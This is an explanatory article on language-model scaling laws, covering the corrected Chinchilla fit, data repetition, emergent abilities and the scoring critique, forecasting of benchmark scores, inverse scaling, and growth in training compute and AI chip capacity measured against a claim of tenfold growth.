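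The published formula did not fit these points well. Part of the error came from rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The larger error came from the fitting program, which stopped before it found the best values, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed. Stopping early also explains why the published uncertainty range for one exponent was only 0.454 to 0.455. Epoch AI estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

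The published constants also implied an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted DeepMind's other two methods and the model it had trained. The corrected constants imply a ratio of about 20. For Chinchilla's compute budget, they give an optimal size of 73 billion parameters, close to the model's actual size.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
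|---|---|---|
| Floor $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Parameter exponent $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Reducible loss at Chinchilla's size | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Reducible loss removed by tenfold compute | 30% | 34% |
| Total loss removed by tenfold compute | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88-fold | 49-fold |

The last four rows are calculations from the constants. A modest change in the floor cuts the estimate of Chinchilla's reducible loss by almost a third, which is a good reason to distrust claims that a model is some exact percentage of the way to the floor. Other constants are even less certain. The refit's estimate of $B$ is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293.

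The advice on splitting a compute budget is more robust than the fitted constants. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's description of its models allowed three different parameter counts, up to 15% apart, but that the choice made no meaningful difference to the best ratio of tokens to parameters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows that the fixed-budget method, which locates the best model size by fitting a parabola to the losses, can give biased estimates because the true curve is not a parabola. The largest errors in that paper, up to 716% on one exponent, come from noisy simulations with very unequal exponents and badly placed models, conditions very different from those in DeepMind's data.

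### When the text runs out

If training text grows in step with parameters, tenfold growth in training compute every year would require about 3.2 times as much text every year. But *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly, citing statistics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

When training text is scarce, the obvious remedy is to use it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this by training about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes over the data. A few passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text. A model of 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

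To extend DeepMind's formula, they replaced the number of tokens with a smaller number of effective tokens:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ is a constant, measured at about 15. By this formula, four passes over the text are worth 3.7 times as much as one, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. If a developer had already used all the available text once, repeating it could keep up with compute growing tenfold a year for less than two and a half years.

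When text is scarce, the best split of compute also changes, and more of any extra compute should go into repeating the text than into adding parameters. With only 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues could cut the loss by more than half compared with a single pass, using about 7,000 times the compute. Mixing Python code into the training text could also double the effective number of tokens, even for models tested only on natural-language tasks.

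Too many passes over the same data can make a model worse. In some models, the loss began to rise partway through training, which the formula above doesn't allow for. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a replacement for the data-limited case and compares it with five earlier formulas. Only one of those five could represent a loss that rises as the model grows.

### Training small models for longer

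DeepMind's rule minimises the loss for a given training budget, but companies also have to pay to run the model. Running the finished model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. The lifetime cost is therefore

$$6\,N D_{\text{train}} + 2\,N D_{\text{use}}$$

For a popular model, the second term can be about as large as the first, and using fewer parameters reduces it. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated the best model size and amount of training text for different levels of demand. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained by DeepMind's rule and expects users to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text until it is equally good uses 17% less compute in total. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use,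 the saving is 28%.

Meta's Llama models show how far developers have taken this. Meta trained the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 models on 15 trillion, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter for a model with 8 billion parameters. Epoch AI's corrected constants predict a loss of about 2.02 for such a model. A developer using the best split between parameters and tokens could reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, but the model would have about 34 billion parameters and take four times as much compute to run.

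Those figures are probably too favorable to the small model. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicts. The fitted constants also varied greatly with the choice of runs. For example, the floor was 0.17 when the formula was fitted to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, and 1.45 when it was fitted to all the runs. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) likewise found that laws fitted only to models trained by DeepMind's rule poorly predicted the loss of models trained for longer.

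The practice makes training compute a less reliable predictor of loss. A company that spends ten times more on training may use part of that money to make the model cheaper to run, and its loss will then fall by less than the compute-optimal law suggests.

### Rival formulas and new designs

Much recent work tests whether DeepMind's formula has the right shape. Barkeshli and colleagues compared it with more flexible methods on the data that Epoch AI had recovered. A small neural network trained to predict the losses had about half the formula's error on held-out runs. Fitting each model size separately reduced the error further, and the data exponent then ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 instead of staying constant. Even so, the neural network's exponent for reducible loss against compute was 0.16, close to the 0.178 from Epoch AI's refit.

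*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test of fitting methods, gives a reason for this pattern. DeepMind's formula can fit the losses well without recovering the true values of its constants, because different combinations of constants produce nearly the same curve. More elaborate formulas do not necessarily help. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas with two, three and five constants to Pythia, a public family of models. The error on the runs used for fitting fell from 4.7% to 2.7% to 2.1%, but the error on the remaining runs fell with three constants and rose sharply with five.

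Other researchers are still trying different forms of the scaling law. *Skaling* (2026) combines DeepMind's exponents with the interaction between parameters and data in OpenAI's 2020 joint formula. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts the loss from all the training settings, including poorly chosen ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold for models of only a few million parameters if researchers tune them carefully, though extrapolating from such small models is risky.

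A scaling law fitted to ordinary models cannot simply take the total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model as $N$, because such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Google's Switch Transformer, for example, had 1.7 trillion parameters in total but needed relatively little compute for its size. Clark and colleagues (2022) found that adding experts helps less as the underlying model grows. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this result understated the benefit, because Clark and colleagues had trained every model on the same number of tokens, as OpenAI had done in 2020.

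The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the text and the training method. Porian and colleagues mention that the developers of MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models, found a higher ratio than DeepMind's, while the Chinese company DeepSeek found that with cleaner text it was better to train larger models on less data. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is best treated as a rough guide for one kind of model.

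The exponent for reducible loss against compute also varies, from about 0.10 in the experiments of Porian and colleagues to 0.178 in Epoch AI's refit. Ten times the compute therefore removes between 21% and 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times the compute at the lower exponent and about 49 times at the higher. The difference is large for someone planning a training run, but it matters less for the tenfold claim, because even with the steepest estimate, ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by only about a third.

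### Why the curves are power laws

Nobody has a complete explanation for the laws. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law can summarise what models do without giving the cause. A popular theory is that the power laws come from the data. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow a power law, with a few very common words and a great many rare ones. If a model learns separate facts or skills in order of frequency, the error from those it has not yet learned will also follow a power law.

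Barkeshli and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with data that contained no power laws. They made a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by repeatedly moving from a point to one of its neighbours, each equally likely. A two-layer Transformer had to predict the next point, just as a language model predicts the next token.

The loss still followed power laws, with an average exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The power law had about 1/7 of the squared error of the best exponential curve for parameters, and 1/24 for data. Fitting better than an exponential is a weak test, so other gently bending curves remain possible. But the experiment does show that this kind of scaling doesn't require power laws in the data. Some other theories don't explain the result well either. One derives the laws from the smooth geometric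 shape of the data, but a sequence of separate points has no obvious shape of that kind.

The kind of training text does affect the slope. When the team trained models on artificial text that preserved only how often one token follows another, the parameter exponent was 0.98. It was 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer Transformer and about 0.5 for real text. The data exponent changed much less. With a fixed amount of data, ten times the parameters would remove about 89% of the reducible loss on the simplest text and 68% on real text.

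Theory offers some support for growing parameters and data at the same rate. Porian and colleagues cite two mathematical studies of simplified networks that both found an exponent of one half. But Barkeshli and colleagues found signs that the best split between parameters and data depends on the training method. When they used a newer rule for setting the initial parameters and learning rates, the best model size grew with compute as about $C^{0.42}$ and the data as $C^{0.58}$. They call the result preliminary, and their models were small.

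They also raise the possibility that the power law in model size comes partly from imperfect training. A small network could often represent a better solution than the one it reaches in training. If researchers could find the ideal training method for each size, small models would improve the most, and the power law might disappear.

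## 2020 to 2025: from lower loss to better performance on tasks

All these laws predict a model's loss, which is its average error on text. The tenfold claim is about what models can do, so supporting it with scaling laws also requires knowing how loss relates to performance on tasks such as answering exam questions or writing code. That relation has proved much less regular than the one between compute and loss.

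### What an average over tokens hides

To answer a question correctly, a model needs a low loss on the tokens of the right answer. The pretraining loss is an average over every token in every document, and Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some documents are much harder to predict than others. If the training text contains nothing like the question, the loss on the answer also depends on how well the model generalises, which may vary with its size.

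Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model learns arithmetic, raising the probability it assigns to those tokens from 10% to 95%. Its loss on each of them falls from 2.30 to 0.05, but its average loss falls by only 0.002. According to DeepMind's formula, training with ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the average by 0.067, about 30 times as much. A model could therefore go from failing at arithmetic to being good at it with almost no visible change in its loss curve. Most of a fall in loss could also come from improvements that don't matter for any task, such as slightly better guesses at punctuation.

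### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a widely read survey, argued that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at about $10^{23}$ FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP or less did no better than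 guessing, while models trained with $3\times10^{23}$ to $5\times10^{23}$ FLOP did much better.

The most instructive case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested trying another. Chinchilla also did no better than chance. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters and $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute, scored above chance. A forecaster with only the earlier results would have seen no improvement and had no reason to expect any.

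Wei and colleagues thought that better training data or methods could lower these thresholds. In one set of experiments, for example, fine-tuning models to follow instructions hurt those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon made it work in smaller models of a different design.

They also raised what became the main objection to their own charts, that gradual progress can look like a jump if a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer. On six of the emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling as small models got larger, even while scores were still near chance. They considered this at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on many classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

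### The scoring critique

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, took the objection much further and argued that the choice of score creates most of the jumps. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the answer has $L$ tokens, then

$$\text{chance of an exact match} \approx p^{L}$$

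For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 80% to 95% increases the exact-match rate from about 11% to 60%. At 50% per token, the model would probably answer none of 100 test questions correctly, and an evaluator might conclude that it lacked the ability entirely. Real tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but assuming independence produces curves much like the published ones.

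Multiple-choice tests are also all-or-nothing, because a model gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If the correct option's probability rises from 30% to 36% and the most likely wrong option's falls from 35% to 32%, the score on the question goes from zero to one.

The team tested the idea by having four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the team scored the answers by exact match, accuracy on the longer ones showed the familiar jump as model size increased. When it rescored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. By adding more test questions, the team also found that even the small models got some answers exactly right, but too rarely for a short test to detect.

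"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that two of the 39 scoring methods in the BIG-bench collection, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps in performance. The paper also describes deliberately producing "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

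According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists replied that this work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. One reason for caution is that scoring can explain the shape of the curves but not how fast they rise. Raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 95% means cutting the loss on each answer token from 0.22 to 0.05. If that loss fell only as fast as the reducible loss in DeepMind's formula, by 30% for each tenfold increase in compute, the climb from 11% to 60% would take about 13,000 times the compute and would appear on a chart as a long slope. When a score climbs that far with only 10 to 100 times the compute, the loss on the answers must be falling much faster than the average loss.

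All-or-nothing scores are also often the ones that matter in practice. An accountant has little use for a total with nine correct digits out of ten, and a program with one wrong token may not run. A model's usefulness for such work can therefore rise abruptly even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

### Thresholds in the loss itself

Du and colleagues looked for jumps in performance that remained even with better scoring. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. They plotted each score against the model's pretraining loss instead of its size or compute.

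Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight of the tasks, including reading comprehension and trivia questions, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its score began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 2.2 figure applies only to the text and tokens in that study, so it cannot be compared with losses measured elsewhere.

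Twenty-eight of the smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, scored close to chance on all four of these tasks. A laboratory with only those models could have concluded that lower loss does not improve exam performance.

To answer the scoring critique, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with smoother measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth (so lower is better), improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always mean a better grasp of the task. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random scores 1.5 on average, while a model that puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less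 confident, without knowing more about the answer. This weakens one part of the case made by Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in toy models that learn to recall sequences of numbers. Larger models gained one of the abilities involved after fewer training examples, but models of every size gained it at about the same loss.

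Chance also affects whether a model can do a task. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained models of the same size from different random starting points, and found that on many tasks a model either succeeded reliably or failed completely. Larger models were more likely to succeed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed up with ten versions of each of five small models from the Pythia family. Abilities appeared abruptly during training, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task. If this also happens in large models, the average score across many training runs could rise smoothly even though each model's score jumps. Developers usually train their largest model only once, so they would see the jump.

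A separate objection is that the abilities are not really new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. This explanation does not settle how suddenly models' scores rise, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still described as contested in 2026.

The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Strict scoring clearly exaggerates many jumps in performance and probably creates some of them, but the results on loss thresholds and random starting points are hard to explain by scoring alone.

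### Forecasts that worked

Developers have sometimes predicted task scores well before training a large model. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company first forecast GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training set. It fitted a power law with a floor,

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

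OpenAI also forecast performance on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python programs. Here it used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of attempts that produce a working program. Averaged over a group of problems, the logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law:

$$-\,\text{average of }\log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

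OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecast for the third-easiest group, the one it chose to chart, was very accurate. Its forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This was a real but narrow success, and OpenAI recorded the predictions before training ended. The method needs problems that the small models can solve occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It therefore could not have predicted when a model would first solve a problem that none of the smaller ones could. The average logarithm of the pass rate also differs from an ordinary score. If a model solves one problem every time and another 1% of the time, its ordinary average is about 50%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 10%.

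Meta used a different method for its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two steps:

1. Meta trained small models with $6\times10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP and measured how the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark changed with compute.
2. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the percentage of questions answered correctly.

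The first step applies the scoring critique by using a quantity that can improve smoothly while the score is still at chance. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the forecast only slightly underestimated the final model's score, although that model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs.

For the second step, however, Meta fitted the S-curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, some of which were trained with far more compute than the small runs, so it already knew roughly how falling loss turned into correct answers at larger scales. A developer at the frontier, with no larger models to draw on, would have to guess more of the curve.

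Apple researchers have since argued that the intermediate step is unnecessary. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to training compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. The law they fitted is nearly the same as the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's programs. Under it, accuracy can rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They fitted it on runs of up to $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions missed by an average of 2 percentage points, and the largest miss was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. They found that the two-step method predicted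 scores less accurately because errors from each step add up.

These results show that much of the reported unreliability comes from poor methods. But Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores are noisy. Like OpenAI's method, their law works for abilities that small models already show. It cannot predict when scores will start to rise if all the available scores are near chance.

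### Tasks that get worse

Larger models do worse on some tasks. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest they ran to find such tasks. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that covered five orders of magnitude of training compute, and awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. Hired workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on each winning task, so the questions were not simply ambiguous.

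McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes.

| Suspected cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake |
| The model imitates common human errors | Given "if P then Q" and "Q is false", conclude that P is false |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Answer a question to which someone has added the word "not" |
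| The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which good bets always won |

The spelling task shows how lower loss can cause worse performance. Most published text is spelled correctly, so a model that predicts text better gives a higher probability to the correct spelling. This makes it more likely to correct a misspelling when a user asks it to copy the word exactly.

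Many of the declines reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, which had about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest, on the same 11 tasks. Performance got steadily worse with scale on only four tasks. On six it got worse and then better, and on one it improved throughout. Adding a single worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four. The team guessed that medium-sized models are capable enough to do the easier task instead of the intended one, while larger models can ignore it. But on several tasks, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. OpenAI found that GPT-4 also reversed the decline on the betting task.

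Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as it did on the contest's test of resistance to instructions hidden in a text. So a short stretch of the curve, rising or falling, is weak evidence of how larger models will perform.

More recent work has found further cases in which larger models do worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models on 1,485 benchmark problems and found 115, or 7.7%, on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion. On these problems the small models averaged 66% and the large ones 42%. The size of that gap means little, because these are, by definition, the problems on which small models did better. The small share of such problems is more informative.

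*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) extends the scoring critique by showing that even the direction of a trend can depend on the score. When models forecast real events, more capable models did better by the Brier score on yes-or-no outcomes. But the same forecasts got worse with capability under a score that assesses the whole range of values a model considers possible, because the stronger models were too confident in their predictions.

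### How many tasks scale predictably

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tried to count how often task scores improve predictably as loss falls. It took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several collections of text, and checked whether each score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did. As the loss fell, scores on the other 28 got worse, changed direction, were noisy, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

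The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of an everyday scene, both groups of models followed the same curve relating loss to performance when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, training on C4 looked much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

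Small changes to the experiment also affected the results. Magnusson and colleagues used ten of the same tasks in a second study, with different model designs and prompts, and sometimes a different number of answer choices. Performance on a test of common sense had changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. Lourie and colleagues excluded one task from their analysis because the software used in the first study marked the wrong answers as correct.

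The share of tasks that improve with scale may be higher than 39%, because a breakthrough task counts as irregular even if the models end up doing very well on it. Some flat results may also mean that the models were too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, but it did in the first, where the models covered a wider range of losses. The authors limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods could make predictions more reliable.

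All three helped develop such a method the following year. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how a language model's scores would change over the rest of a training run, after seeing the first 20%. They gave it the probability that the model assigned to each of 256,000 tokens, rather than the average loss. On 66 tasks, its predictions missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the team supplied the curve with the true loss at every later point.

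The experiment also tested how much the average loss helps with prediction. On eight of the ten benchmarks that the paper lists separately, a version of the network that saw only past scores predicted better than one that also saw the average loss. The average therefore added little to the past scores, while the individual token probabilities added more. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the method forecasts the rest of a training run already under way, which is easier than forecasting a model that nobody has started to train.

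Lourie is also an author of *Small-Scale Experiments*, which takes a more hopeful view of loss. It relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same text with equal loss have equal abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. This agrees with Du and colleagues' result. It is also consistent with the irregular curves, because two models can be at the same point on a curve even if its shape is unknown. The rule has exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks.

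### Slow loss, fast or slow capability

An S-shaped curve like Meta's shows why the same fall in loss can be worth a lot or almost nothing. Take a multiple-choice test with four options, on which guessing scores 25%, and let the score depend on the loss $\ell$ on the correct answers as

$$\text{score} = 25\% + \frac{75\%}{1 + e^{10(\ell - 1)}}$$

The constants are only for illustration. Three equal cuts in the loss then have very different effects:

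| Fall in loss on the answers | Change in score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 1.40 | 25.5% to 26.3% | 0.8 points |
| 1.05 to 0.95 | 53.3% to 71.7% | 18.4 points |
| 0.60 to 0.50 | 98.7% to 99.5% | 0.8 points |

A model family might be at a different point on this curve for each task. The same training run could then sharply improve results in mathematics but produce no visible change on a test that is still too hard, or on one where the previous model already scored near the maximum. The slow fall in loss found by Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues therefore neither rules out nor establishes fast growth in capability, because the scaling laws do not predict where the steep parts of the curve are or how many useful tasks are close to one.

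The curves also make it easy to find a tenfold improvement. In the ten-token example, raising accuracy per token from 50% to 80% multiplies exact matches by 110, while raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies them by 1.5, so neither factor describes a steady rate of growth.

Longer tasks are a better test of the tenfold claim, because length has no upper limit. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, the longest answer that it completes without error half the time has

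$$L_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}$$

tokens. That is 13.5 tokens at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the loss per token doubles the length. If the loss on answers fell by 30% for every tenfold increase in compute, as the reducible loss does in DeepMind's formula, the length would grow by 43%, and a tenfold gain in length would take almost three million times the compute.

Real growth can be much faster than this. Models can notice and correct their own mistakes, and the loss on useful tokens can fall faster than the average loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that developers can also improve a model after pretraining without changing its pretraining compute. After reinforcement learning, for example, two models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in ability.

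## 2018 to 2026: how fast compute and efficiency have grown

Musk's original remark was about computing power, so anyone can check it against counts of operations and chips, leaving capability aside for the moment.

For a few years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 11.5-fold a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten. This is the closest finding to the tenfold claim in the research on compute, but it is only about a ninth of the yearly growth that Musk described in 2024.

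Where a developer had published enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations in the network and multiplied by the number of training examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of training, assuming the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with the total increase of 300,000-fold.

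The analysis left out bulk computing capacity of the kind Musk described, because the compute used for a single model seemed the best guide to how powerful the leading models are.

Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and until 2014 most results came from eight or fewer. By 2016 large projects were using 10 to 100. Going from two chips to hundreds is fairly cheap, but a field can do it only once. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon.

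Growth fell behind the trend almost at once. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* reports that compute in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend predicted about ten doublings. GPT-3 gives a rough check. 300,000 times AlexNet's training compute is about 1,700 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 took 3,640 in 2020, only about twice as much, whereas two years at the old rate would have multiplied the record by 130.

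### Training runs since 2020

Growth then resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. For AI models of all kinds, it reports growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

The fivefold rate comes from a trend through the five largest models at each date, so it does not depend on one extreme run. Comparing two individual runs gives a similar rate. GPT-3 used about $3.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, and xAI's Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists, used about $5\times10^{26}$ in 2025. Compute therefore grew 1,600-fold in a little over five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

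Most of this growth in compute comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the computing performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The product of these rates, 5.2, is very close to the growth in compute. Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar from all the chips sold in a quarter, adjusted for inflation. This measure barely changed until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

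The figures for recent models are less certain than those for GPT-3. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter counts, amounts of training data or training times of several of their largest models. In such cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware and how long the developer used it. When it can't do that, it may infer compute from the model's benchmark scores. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a chart of compute, but using estimates inferred from scores as evidence that more compute produces higher scores would be circular.

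### Chips coming online

Musk's claim concerns new installations rather than the total stock of chips. Both are usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024. The figures below come from subtracting successive totals in the AI Index, which uses Epoch AI's data.

| Half-year | Capacity added, in H100-equivalents | Multiple of previous half-year |
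|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 0.16 million | |
| First half of 2023 | 0.36 million | 2.3 |
| Second half of 2023 | 0.93 million | 2.6 |
| First half of 2024 | 2.05 million | 2.2 |
| Second half of 2024 | 3.26 million | 1.6 |
| First half of 2025 | 5.76 million | 1.8 |

Musk said "a factor of 10 every six months" in February 2024, just after the fastest half-year in the table, when the factor was 2.6. The 2.2 for early 2024 is somewhat too high, because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start then. Since 2024, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

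Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that these estimates count chips ready for installation, some of which take time to come online, and that most have a 90% range spanning a factor of about two. An error of that size in one half-year could not turn 2.6-fold growth into tenfold growth. Capacity could come online much faster than chips arrive only if installation delays shrank rapidly.

Musk's data centres show the same gap. Epoch AI puts his company's Colossus 1 at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Colossus 2, in Memphis, now has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and is the largest known AI data centre. That is fifteenfold growth in 26 months, whereas tenfold growth every six months would have produced a more than 20,000-fold increase. Across all companies, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

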